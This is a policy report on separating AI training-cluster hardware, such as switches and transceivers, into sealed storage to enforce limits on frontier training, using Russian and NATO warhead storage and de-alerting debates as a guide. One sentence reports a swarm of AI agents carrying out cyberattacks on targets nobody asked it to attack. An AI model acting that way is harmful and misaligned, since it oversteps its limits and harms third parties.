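# Storing Critical AI Hardware Parts Separately: Lessons from Nuclear De-alerting

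## What separating AI hardware would mean, and where the idea stands

Separating AI hardware means removing some of the parts that a computing cluster needs to train AI models and storing them under seal somewhere else. The stored parts might be network switches, the modules that send data down optical fibres, memory, or power equipment, while the chips that do the calculating stay in place. Governments could use separation to back up an agreement that halts or caps the training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. A party that wanted to start training again would first have to fetch the parts and rebuild the cluster, which takes time and which other parties might see happening. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where some states keep warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them.

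### What a training cluster consists of

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in the same package and supplies data fast enough to prevent idle time.

A training cluster connects many accelerators (more than a hundred thousand in the largest clusters) so that they can train one model together. It uses two networks. The scale-up network links accelerators within a server or rack. The scale-out network links the racks through switches, cables and optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light at one end of a fibre and back at the other. Per accelerator, the scale-out network is roughly a tenth as fast as the scale-up network.

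This hardware needs industrial-scale power and cooling. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), so 100,000 of them would give off up to 120 megawatts, not counting other equipment. Designers still pack accelerators densely because shorter cables cost less and carry signals with less delay.

The cables matter because groups of accelerators use them to combine their results during training. Each group holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. At every step, each group calculates a small correction to each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters). The groups must average their corrections before the next step begins, an operation called an all-reduce. A training run repeats this many thousands of times.

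Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and two bytes per correction, or 2 terabytes of corrections in all. If each copy of the model is spread over 1,000 accelerators, each accelerator holds 2 gigabytes of corrections and, with a common method of averaging, sends about 4 gigabytes. That takes 0.08 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 32 seconds over a link of 1 gigabit per second. If the calculation itself takes 5 seconds and does not overlap with the sending, the slow link stretches each step from about 5 seconds to 37, and a 100-day run to about two years. This example understates the slowdown because it leaves out the traffic within each copy of the model, which is also heavy. But it overstates the slowdown for runs that use low-communication training methods, which exchange data far less often. Experiments have to show how much of the gap those methods close.

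Engineers have a measure for this property of a cluster, bisection bandwidth. Split the cluster into two equal halves and add up the bandwidth of every link that crosses the split; the bisection bandwidth is the smallest total that any such split gives:

bisection bandwidth = min over equal splits of Σ (bandwidth of the links crossing the split)

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) ranks it as the main factor in how well training scales across a cluster. Network parts are an obvious candidate for removal because, without the switches that join the racks, the measure drops towards zero even though every accelerator still works.

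### Why inference could continue

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Each copy of the model handles its own requests and has little need to exchange data with other copies, so a company can serve millions of people from many small groups of accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of ways to check compliance, treats 64 leading chips as a high requirement for running a model. A frontier training cluster can have a thousand times as many chips.

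Separation is more appealing than a general shutdown because, in principle, a cluster without its scale-out network could keep serving customers but could not train a frontier model in any useful time. In practice, the boundary between training and inference is blurred. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and software adjusts it towards the successful ones. Much of the computing goes into making those attempts, which is inference.

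### The analogy with nuclear de-alerting, and where it fails

De-alerting covers reversible physical changes that lengthen the time needed to use a nuclear weapon. For example, a state can store warheads apart from their missiles, or pile earth on a silo lid so that heavy machinery has to clear it before a launch. The state keeps the same number of weapons, but a launch takes hours, days or weeks instead of minutes. Supporters valued the extra time for decisions, while critics doubted that inspectors could verify the measures or that the measures would hold up in a crisis.

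When de-alerting is applied to AI, the accelerator corresponds to the missile and the removed part to the warhead. The aim is to provide time and warning, not to disarm, so the parties keep their accelerators and can restore the full cluster. This mapping is an inference from the nuclear case, and it fails in several respects.

Unlike missiles in silos, accelerators do lawful civilian work every day, so their owners lose money whenever a measure idles them, and technicians go in and out of the building all the time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that the more accelerators a sealed enclosure holds, the more likely it is that one will fail and somebody will have to open the enclosure. An inspector therefore learns less from seeing people with tools in a data centre, where they are a normal sight, than from seeing people with a crane around a missile silo.

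Unlike warheads, the removed parts are also commercial goods, and companies sell switches and transceivers in bulk. The accelerators, which stay in place, are much harder to replace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated their production is: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government that broke an agreement would still have its accelerators, so it might leave the sealed parts untouched and buy new ones. Separation can therefore delay it for no longer than it takes to recover the old parts or find replacements, whichever is faster.

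The third difference favours the scheme. A nuclear weapon is close to ready once crews have mated the warhead to its missile, but a reassembled cluster still needs weeks or months to complete a frontier training run. Breakout time, the time from a decision to break an agreement until the forbidden result exists, is therefore reassembly time plus training time, and other parties can act during both. However, a developer that had stopped halfway through a run could resume from a saved copy and would need only the remaining training time.

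### Where the idea stands in late 2026

Interest in checking what AI developers do with their hardware has grown during 2026, partly because prominent people in the industry now want to slow down. In September, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic published a plan for doing so, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He states that pacing does not mean halting training. Separation would go much further than he asks, and fits most naturally under a halt or a hard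 cap. It is most relevant to his last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, where he acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario and policy recommendation from the AI Futures Project, is more ambitious. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and send all of them to data centres that each side can audit. The plan calls its enforcement method mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia, where they run only while China keeps sending "continue" messages, and China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If one side cheats, the other destroys its data centres.

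Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether a government would go through with it, since the losses would be certain, immediate and enormous, and the cheating side would already be ahead. Separation has an advantage here (again by inference), because its delay is already in place and does not depend on anyone's willingness to bomb a data centre. But Forethought's main objection applies to separation as well. Plan A lets computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while software progress waits. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing speeds up a runaway process of AI improving AI about fivefold. If that process would otherwise take a year, it would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. These figures extend one rule of thumb across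 a ten-thousandfold increase in computing, so they are rough at best. If they are anywhere near right, though, a long training run can't be relied on to provide most of the breakout time, and a scheme that keeps accelerators in place would also need to limit their number.

Plan A includes a form of stored hardware. Forethought mentions in a footnote that countries hold some computing capacity in "cold storage", beyond the reach of mutual destruction, in their pre-deal proportions: 80 per cent for the United States, 8 for China and 12 for everyone else. This capacity is a reserve in case the deal fails. Separation would store parts for nearly the opposite purpose, to make a quick restart harder.

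Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that the US and China had agreed to keep talking about AI safety and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the meeting as their first AI dialogue and notes that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) records that the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that followed ended without a formal AI agreement. The proposed notification system is much more limited than an arrangement under which foreign inspectors seal crates of American or Chinese switches.

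Researchers have gone further than diplomats. In May 2026, before Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop in the United States to work on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. They discussed methods ranging from cryptographic proofs to analogue sensors (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In November, Shih, Song and colleagues sorted the approaches open to the two countries into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautioned that the mechanisms vary in maturity (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar judgement but estimates that a determined government could have minimal versions of many of them within months. Removing parts and locking them up should be among the quicker ones to set up, since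 it needs no new chips.

The closest provision to separate storage in a treaty text is a clause about switching hardware off, in the draft agreement that Scher and co-authors published in 2025. The agreement would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that Article VII has the parties power off hardware when verification cannot give assurance about what it is doing, and continuously verify that it stays off. They consider complete shutdown reliable as a last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. However, the operator can also restore power from that point, and monitors would notice at about the moment the cluster came back into service. The clause therefore provides warning but almost no delay. Storing parts separately would add that delay, but the draft does not require it.

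As of early December 2026, no published text appears to propose storing cluster parts separately from accelerators as an arms-control measure. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and sort their policies into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection. None of these categories covers removing and storing parts, although the comparison merges similar policies, so a passing mention could have been lost. Five of the eight proposals restrict bandwidth or latency, and four include kill switches. The closest arrangement is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where accelerators sit in small pods with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside, and inspectors and cameras check that nobody changes the wiring. Separation would add a custodian who holds the fast networking equipment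 and can return it.

Any such scheme can cover only the accelerators that governments have declared or that others have found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies presumably know of more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones.

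### The order of the decisions

The designer of a separation scheme can start by studying how Russia and NATO keep nuclear warheads away from missiles and aircraft, what de-alerting was supposed to achieve, and why so many officials resisted it. The next step is to decide how long it should take to return the hardware to use, which depends on how fast other parties could respond and how much notice a party must give before it withdraws. That delay guides the choice of which parts to store separately. The choice is harder with some hardware, because newer systems build the network into the rack, and co-packaged optics put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip.

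The designer may have to choose different parts to remove if the accelerators can still do too much training without the missing ones, or if a government could buy substitutes too quickly. If the choice passes both tests, the designer has to decide whether physical removal is worth the trouble or whether a coded lock would be enough, like the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. Removal also requires deciding who holds the parts and how inspectors seal, count and watch them. Only then can anyone estimate how long reassembly would take and compare that with the delay the agreement needs. The estimate will soon go out of date, because stored parts age and manufacturers bring out faster ones.

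## How Russia and NATO store warheads apart from missiles and aircraft

Russia and the United States both store their non-strategic nuclear weapons apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. These are shorter-range weapons, such as bombs for fighter aircraft and warheads for battlefield missiles, which the treaties on intercontinental forces do not cover. But both countries' strategic missiles in silos, and most of those on submarines, carry their warheads all the time and can launch within minutes. The two countries therefore store warheads separately mainly when they do not expect to need them at once.

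No treaty requires Russia or NATO to store warheads apart from missiles and aircraft. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and stop routinely carrying tactical ones on ships. In October, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and promised to move many of the remaining Soviet weapons into central storage. *Lock Them Up* (2017), a report by Pavel Podvig and Javier Serrat for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces what became of these pledges. The United States reportedly finished its cuts by 1994. Russia's cuts have been harder for outsiders to follow because Moscow does not publish the size of its tactical nuclear force and its officials have made unclear statements about it.

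### Russian depots and their custodian

The best public estimate of that force is about 1,794 warheads, from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. They assign 767 to the navy, 488 to the air force, 307 to air, missile and coastal defence, and 232 to ground-launched missiles. They have little confidence in the exact figure because nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so the number of launchers is a poor guide to the number of warheads.

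The 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence (12th GUMO) holds all of Russia's stored warheads. It collects them from the assembly plant, stores and services them, and drives them to the combat units. According to UNIDIR, the directorate gives up custody only when a weapon is on a missile or aircraft that is going on combat duty. In peacetime, the directorate therefore holds the warheads for short-range missiles, while the crews who would fire them hold the missiles.

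The 2017 report counted 12 large national-level depots and 34 smaller stores at or near military bases. Kristensen and Korda's team now estimates that there are about 40 permanent sites, about 10 of them national-level. Each base-level store has a parent depot, which may be far away. The store in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic, is more than 1,000 kilometres from its parent depot near Cherepovets. At a bomber base, the store may be only a few kilometres from the runway.

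Russia has long said that all its non-strategic warheads are in "central" storage, but it has never specified which sites it means. In a survey of nuclear weapons in Europe, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) place most of the warheads, and perhaps all, in national-level depots. Any warheads kept in base-level stores instead would be a few kilometres from their launchers rather than hundreds, and nobody outside Russia could easily tell.

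### From the depot to a loaded launcher

Under Russian doctrine, warheads would start to move in what is called the "threatening period". The 12th GUMO would then take them from a national-level depot to a base-level store, which might serve as a signal to an opponent. In a real crisis, it would take them straight to the combat units.

The procedure for a ballistic missile such as the Iskander, which has a range of about 350 kilometres, appears to be as follows. A 12th GUMO crew loads the warhead, still in its container, onto a special truck and drives it to a meeting point away from the missile base. The missile unit brings the missile there. The 12th GUMO crew attaches ("mates") the warhead, and the two crews move the armed missile from its transporter to the launcher. The missile unit takes custody only after this transfer. Gravity bombs need no mating, so 12th GUMO troops guard them at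 the airfield until loading them onto an aircraft that is ready to take off.

All but two of the national-level depots have mobile units for this work. These units can probably look after warheads in the field for days or even weeks, but the warheads must eventually go back to a proper storage site.

Russia has published no official time for the whole sequence. It came closest during an exercise in May 2026, when the Chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that troops had delivered nuclear munitions and transferred them to Russian and Belarusian units on 19 and 20 May. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes footage of a 12th GUMO convoy meeting a Belarusian Iskander unit in the field and handing over a warhead, probably a dummy. The launchers then drove to a new area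 and simulated a launch.

The two-day figure is thus official in a sense, but it is weak evidence. Gerasimov called the drill a surprise check, yet Belarus had announced its part on 18 May (Taha, 2026, *Belarus launches drills involving Russian nuclear weapons*), so crews could have packed the trucks beforehand. After a real order, attacks on roads might also slow them down.

### The depot in Belarus

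Since 2023 Russia has extended this system to its ally Belarus, which operates the launchers while Russia keeps the warheads. *Russia and Belarus Held Major Nuclear Drill*, by Taranov and Sivitsky, puts the number of launchers at 8 to 12 Iskanders. The commander of the 12th GUMO has said that his troops will hold the warheads until Russia orders their release to Belarusian units in a crisis.

Satellite images show a Cold War depot near Asipovichy, about 11 kilometres from the probable Iskander base, gaining a four-layered security perimeter, air-defence positions and a rail line. The rail line and its loading platform were still unfinished in March 2026. Belarusian president Alexander Lukashenko said in December 2024 that his country was hosting dozens of Russian warheads. Ukraine's foreign intelligence chief contradicted him in May 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Belarus has nuclear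 weapon delivery systems but no Russian warheads*. Kristensen and colleagues find no conclusive public evidence either way. Russia may plan to keep the warheads at a depot near Bryansk, several hours away by truck, and have Belarusian aircraft fly to Russia to collect their bombs.

Outsiders have to rely on small physical clues, which can suggest what an aircraft might carry but can't establish what is in a bunker. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Lida Shuffle* (2026) compares photographs of practice bombs on Belarusian Su-25 aircraft. The practice bombs from 2024 are large, while those from 2026 are much smaller than any known Russian non-strategic weapon. It also examines the pylons, the mounts under the wing, because older Soviet nuclear bombs needed extra electrical connectors to keep the warhead warm.

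Moving a depot closer to the launchers is slow and conspicuous. A former American official who worked alongside the 12th GUMO for decades told the Federation of American Scientists that a storage site in Belarus might need about 100 of the directorate's staff, including guards and warhead technicians. Building and equipping such a site could take many months, according to the federation's *Video Indicates that Lida Air Base Might Get Russian "Nuclear Sharing" Mission*.

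### American bombs under European aircraft

Under NATO's arrangement, almost no distance separates the bombs from the aircraft. The bombs lie in underground vaults, up to four in each, beneath the floors of the hardened shelters where the aircraft park. The United States has about 200 B61 gravity bombs, roughly half of them at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to the teaching site nonproliferation-elearning.eu. These figures are expert estimates, since governments do not disclose numbers or locations.

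NATO relies on American custody to keep bombs separate from host countries' aircraft, whereas Russia relies on distance. At four of the bases, an American squadron of about 110 people receives, guards and maintains the bombs, and hands them to the commander of the host country's strike wing only on the orders of the US leadership. At Aviano in Italy, an American fighter wing has this job. Each bomb also has a coded lock, the permissive action link, as a backup to the guards. Belgium can therefore train pilots and own aircraft for a nuclear mission but cannot carry it out alone.

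As of 2017, the United States stored nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey but stationed no fighter wing there, and Turkish pilots were reportedly no longer certified for nuclear strikes. American aircraft would have had to fly in from elsewhere to collect the bombs. UNIDIR considers this the closest NATO comes to real separation, although it was the result of basing the aircraft elsewhere rather than moving the bombs.

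The US Air Force defends the vaults by arguing that bombs spread out among the aircraft are quicker to use and more likely to survive an attack than bombs in a central depot, which is a single target. But security incidents at the Belgian and Dutch bases in 2010 and 2014 suggest that many small stores are hard to guard well.

In the 2000s, NATO said its nuclear-capable aircraft would need months to be ready, compared with minutes during the Cold War. Lifting a bomb out of the shelter floor and loading it onto an aircraft in the same shelter can't take months, so most of that time was presumably for certifying crews, planning and consultation among allies. A government in a hurry could shorten all of these. The figure also predates Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so it would be unwise to rely on it now.

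### Other cases, and how they compare

For a long time, China went further than Russia or NATO in keeping warheads apart from missiles. *Evidence of absence*, by Podvig, Snyder and Wan, records that as of 2018 analysts believed China operated even its intercontinental missiles without warheads. In 2024, however, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged for the first time that China might have put a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. China could do this without breaking any agreement or asking anyone's permission.

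The United States has also stored some strategic weapons away from their aircraft. In 2018, all the nuclear weapons for the B-52 bombers at Barksdale in Louisiana were at Minot in North Dakota, about 1,900 kilometres away, but the Air Force planned to rebuild the storage site at Barksdale so it could keep weapons there again.

The table sets the main arrangements side by side. Times marked "inferred" follow from the distances and handling steps; no government has confirmed them.

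| Arrangement | Distance | Custodian | Time to readiness | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, national-level depots | Up to 1,000 km or more | 12th GUMO | Hours to days (inferred) | None |
| Russia, base-level stores | Often a few km | 12th GUMO | Hours (inferred) | None |
| Belarus | About 11 km from Asipovichy, or several hours by road from Bryansk | 12th GUMO | Within two days in the 2026 exercise (official); hours possible (inferred) | None |
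| NATO bases with host aircraft | Metres | US Air Force | Months (official, 2000s); hours for the physical steps (inferred) | None |
| Incirlik, as of 2017 | Bombs on site, aircraft at other bases | US Air Force | Flight time plus loading (inferred) | None |
| China, as of 2018 | Not public | Chinese military | Not public | None |

These times are for one weapon or a handful. Preparing a whole force takes longer, because crews and equipment are limited. Kristensen and colleagues made a related estimate of how fast Russia could add warheads to its strategic forces now that the New START treaty has expired. They think Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days, but that fully loading its submarines could take months and reconfiguring every intercontinental missile could take several years.

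### Proposals to verify that bases are empty

Inspectors have never fully and directly verified a removal of nuclear weapons, according to Podvig and colleagues. Other governments have relied on watching missiles being destroyed or on circumstantial evidence. The United States withdrew its weapons from South Korea under the 1991 pledges and formally confirmed in 2005 that none remained, but North Korea was still demanding their removal in 2016. North Korea may have had other reasons for raising the matter, but the United States had no inspection record to show that the weapons were gone.

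Podvig and Serrat's proposal for Europe would turn the existing practice of storing warheads separately into a binding agreement. Russia and the United States would move all their non-strategic warheads into a few central depots. Inspectors would check only that the other bases held no warheads, without ever seeing a warhead or learning how many there were. They would therefore not have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design, which is the hardest problem in nuclear verification.

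The parties would start by exchanging two lists. The first would name the depots where warheads are allowed, which are closed to inspectors. The second would name the sites where warheads are banned, with coordinates and a diagram showing every bunker suitable for storing them. After initial visits to check the lists, inspectors would make random visits to sites on the second list. If they found a container large enough for a warhead, the host would have to use radiation detectors to show that it was not nuclear, a procedure the START treaties already used for objects on missiles and bombers. Each side could also request a few special inspections elsewhere.

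The plan is meant to provide assurance in ordinary times. It lets both sides deploy weapons for exercises, after giving notice, and suspend the arrangement in a crisis. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), on a field trial of this kind of inspection in Switzerland, adds that greater distance lowers the risk of misunderstanding in a crisis and removes the weapons from areas where fighting is likely.

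Neither government has adopted the plan, which is also politically difficult for NATO because the alliance has no central depot in Europe. The bombs could go to the main American store in New Mexico, but some allies would see that as a withdrawal.

### Consequences for separating AI hardware

All the working arrangements serve the country that owns the warheads. They protect it against theft, accidents and unauthorised use, and it can end them when it likes. They are good evidence that a specialised custodian can hold critical parts for decades and return them on command, but they do little to show that rivals would accept the delay from separate storage as a limit on each other, which an agreement on AI training would require.

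Such an agreement would need to combine storage at a distance, a custodian the owner does not control, and inspection. Russia's depots provide the distance, and the NATO bases have a foreign custodian, though it is an ally that the host country invited. Inspection exists only in proposals and trials.

Judging from the nuclear proposals, some inspections would be easier for network switches than for warheads. Switch designs are far less sensitive, so inspectors could open the crates in the depot and record serial numbers, as well as check that the data centre has no switches. But the check for absence would be weaker, because switches can be stored in cardboard boxes in any dry warehouse. Long-term warhead storage needs guards, ventilation and maintenance equipment, which inspectors can look for even when the bunker is empty.

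However, the scale of AI training favours separation, because one reconnected rack cannot train a frontier model. The time to reconnect a cluster is therefore best compared with the time to arm a whole nuclear force, which is limited by the number of trained crews, rather than the few hours needed to arm a single missile.

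## What de-alerting was meant to achieve and why it was resisted

Advocates of de-alerting in the 1990s wanted to increase the time needed to launch the long-range missiles that the United States and Russia kept fully assembled and ready to fire within minutes. They feared a launch by mistake more than a deliberate attack. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) estimated that the two countries could together fire more than 5,000 warheads within half an hour, which left very little time to find out whether an alarm was real.

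### The 1995 false alarm and the minutes available

Their main example was a rocket that Russian radar crews saw rising off the coast of Norway on 25 January 1995. A missile from an American submarine in those waters could have dropped eight warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes. The crews alerted their superiors, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch, the first time anyone had done so in an emergency. After about eight minutes, officers worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before their procedures would have required them to respond. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia about it weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

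*De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, points out that others saw the same episode as the system working properly, since Russia raised its readiness, checked, and stood down. The incident fits both readings. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) notes more generally that a false alarm without a launch may be evidence of good safeguards or of good luck.

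The shortage of time is easier to establish. Russian procedures allowed less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide what to do and send out the order. The disarmament group Global Zero estimated that an American president would have at most 12 minutes to decide. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for UNIDIR, quotes the group's breakdown of the earlier steps, in which the warning centre might have three minutes to judge whether the attack was real and commanders might have 30 seconds to brief the president on the options.

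Both militaries accepted this haste because they wanted to be able to launch on warning, before incoming warheads destroyed the missiles in their silos. American officials denied that this was their policy, but they kept the option. Russia had more reason to use it, because in 1997 it typically had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea and left most of its truck-mounted missiles in garages. If technicians on both sides made a quick launch physically impossible, leaders would have to wait out an alarm, and they would know within about half an hour if it was false.

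### The proposed measures

The simplest measure was to send a crew into each silo to pin open the switch that lets the rocket engine ignite. Crews would have to return to every silo to undo it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) still argued for this step, partly because it is quick and the Air Force has used it before. Technicians could also disable the mechanism that opens a silo's lid, so that only heavy equipment could lift it. Russian experts, who said their country had nowhere to store thousands of warheads, considered removing the battery that powers a missile's guidance system, or replacing the nose cone with a flat cover that would shelter the warheads but prevent the missile from flying.

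Submarines needed different treatment. About half the American missile submarines at sea were already on "modified alert", on their way to their launch stations and some 18 hours from being able to fire. The Navy could leave most of them in that state. Removing warheads would take the longest to reverse, and Blair and his co-authors hoped that both countries would eventually do this to most of their missiles. They wanted the United States to act first, without a treaty, and thought that both countries could do most of the work within a year or two.

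Blair set out a more detailed sequence in a later chapter, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*. The most systematic critique was *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons. Karas judged each measure by how much delay it would add and whether the other side could check it. The table combines these estimates.

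| Measure | Claimed time to reverse | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Seconds (Blair and colleagues) | No method |
| Pin open the ignition switches in silos | About a day for most of the force (Blair) | Random inspections, with modest confidence |
| Disable silo lids or pile rocks on them | Hours per silo, as a goal (Karas) | Inspections, because fake rocks could fool satellites |
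| Disable the launchers of truck-mounted missiles | At least a few hours (Blair and colleagues) | Frequent inspections at bases; harder in the field |
| Keep submarines at sea on modified alert | 18 to 24 hours (Blair and colleagues) | No practical method |
| Store warheads in empty silos and launch tubes beside unarmed missiles | Days to weeks (Blair) | Joint monitoring of warheads and launchers |
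| Move warheads to storage | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for tens or hundreds (Karas) | Satellites, inspections of missiles, and possibly a count of stored warheads |

Blair expected the US Air Force to need years to put warheads back on all its land-based missiles, because it was short of transport equipment, workshops, installation gear and trained crews. Karas thought that reinstalling the warheads would take longer than driving them to the missiles. If so, a more distant depot would add little to the total delay. A government could shorten the delay considerably by buying equipment and training crews, and none of the proposals clearly forbade that.

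### Why deeper de-alerting needs better verification

Blair argues that de-alerting measures become easier to verify as they become more drastic. An inspector can look inside a missile and confirm that the warhead is gone, but a pinned switch is less convincing because a technician can reset it and the missile may have a backup circuit. Blair adds that verification also matters more as the measures become more drastic. A handful of hidden warheads makes almost no difference while each side has thousands ready to fire, but it could destroy most of the other side's warheads once both sides have locked theirs in a few depots.

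The fewer missiles a country secretly rearms, the harder it is for inspectors to catch it. Suppose a country has 500 supposedly disarmed missiles, and inspectors open ten at random. If the country has rearmed 50, the inspectors have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has rearmed five, their chance is about 10 per cent.

Blair set conditions for moving warheads to depots. Inspectors would have to account for every weapon, and the other nuclear powers would have to join, since even a small arsenal could threaten the depots. The parties would also need agreed rules for re-alerting and perhaps limits on conventional forces, which could attack a rival's depots or bases while the rival was reloading. The depots would have to withstand a small nuclear attack.

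Karas doubted that counting the stored warheads would add much, because a country with spares elsewhere could arm its missiles without touching the depot. Inspectors would therefore have to check the missiles anyway. He preferred remote sensors on silo doors, which would promptly reveal large-scale reloading. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000) compared the cost and effectiveness of several such systems. Blair wanted inspectors to monitor the warheads too, so they would be more likely to notice re-alerting in time.

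### The objections

Opponents worried most about a crisis in which both countries started reassembling their weapons. Bailey and Barish write that neither side would know whether the other intended to stop once its missiles were ready. Each would have practised reloading as fast as possible, perhaps at the expense of safety. The slower side would know that, until it caught up, it could not fire back with much of its force.

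De-alerting creates a reason to strike early, because a country that sees its rival returning its missiles to alert may decide to attack before they are usable. As a candidate, Barack Obama had promised to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert". But his administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, rejected lower alert rates on the grounds that they could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

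A government might also be too cautious to re-alert at all. Bailey and Barish expected the United States to hesitate, because restoring its weapons would look like preparation for war. They quote Senator Bob Smith, who for this reason thought de-alerting should count as permanent disarmament. The prediction of hesitation is compatible with the prediction of a race to re-alert, because one country might hesitate while its opponent does not.

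Storage was also a problem, because a few depots make easy targets and many small ones are hard to guard, as at the NATO bases. No one could prove that a country had declared all its warheads, and Bailey and Barish considered it impossible to rule out duplicates. They also expected a country in a crisis to treat resident inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access, which would alarm the other side just when it most needed information.

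Karas looked for de-alerting measures that would meet five criteria and found none that convincingly met them all. Each side had to be able to see what the other had done. The measures also had to be affordable, leave enough weapons able to survive an attack, take both sides about the same time to reverse, and not obstruct the START negotiations on reducing long-range weapons.

Equal timing was especially difficult because the two forces were so different. Some Russian missiles carried ten warheads, so Russia would regain more firepower from each missile it reloaded. The United States could put its bombers back on alert within days and had far more submarines safely at sea. The same rule for both countries could therefore give either one a head start, depending on which weapons it covered.

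Even so, Karas saw some value in delay. He compared the two powers to gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns and fight, but they have had time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. He thought the measures suited weapons that both countries had already agreed to eliminate, since neither would need to restore those in a crisis.

### The replies

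Kristensen and McKinzie call the objection that countries would race to re-alert in a crisis a "straw man". Both countries already plan to send more submarines to sea, disperse bombers and load extra warheads in a crisis, so the danger exists today. They would rather have a race that takes three months than one that takes three hours. Their argument works well against the view that the present arrangement is free of races, but less well against the objection itself, because a slower race can also leave one side ahead for longer.

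They also argue that no sane government would strike first, even against a de-alerted opponent. In their simplest example, each country has ten missiles in silos, each carrying ten warheads, and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any one missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. That leaves a 40 per cent risk that at least one missile survives and destroys up to ten of the attacker's cities. If all the real forces of 2012 had been off alert, they estimate that 88 American and 37 Russian warheads in silos would have survived a surprise attack. The 37 Russian warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities.

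These figures depend on the warheads staying in scattered silos. If a country gathered all its warheads in one depot, and an attack had the same 95 per cent chance of destroying it, the chance that any survived would fall from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. The calculation therefore supports pinned switches and blocked lids much more than central storage. On the other hand, Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost none of the studies they reviewed had analysed the crisis opponents warned about. Any that did appeared to be secret.

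The usual answer to the depot problem was to hide some of the weapons. The 1997 proposal would have left up to 576 American warheads on six submarines at sea, a day away from firing but safe from attack. Russia would have kept between 128 and 400 on two submarines, plus 9 to 18 on trucks hidden in the countryside. Blair's later design avoided central depots by having the United States put unarmed missiles in 225 silos and their warheads in 225 others, and do something similar inside its submarines. Counting some bomber weapons, each country would have a reserve of about 500 warheads that no small attack could eliminate. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009) reports that Russian and American experts who met that year also thought survivable forces, together with dialogue, could address the fear of a race.

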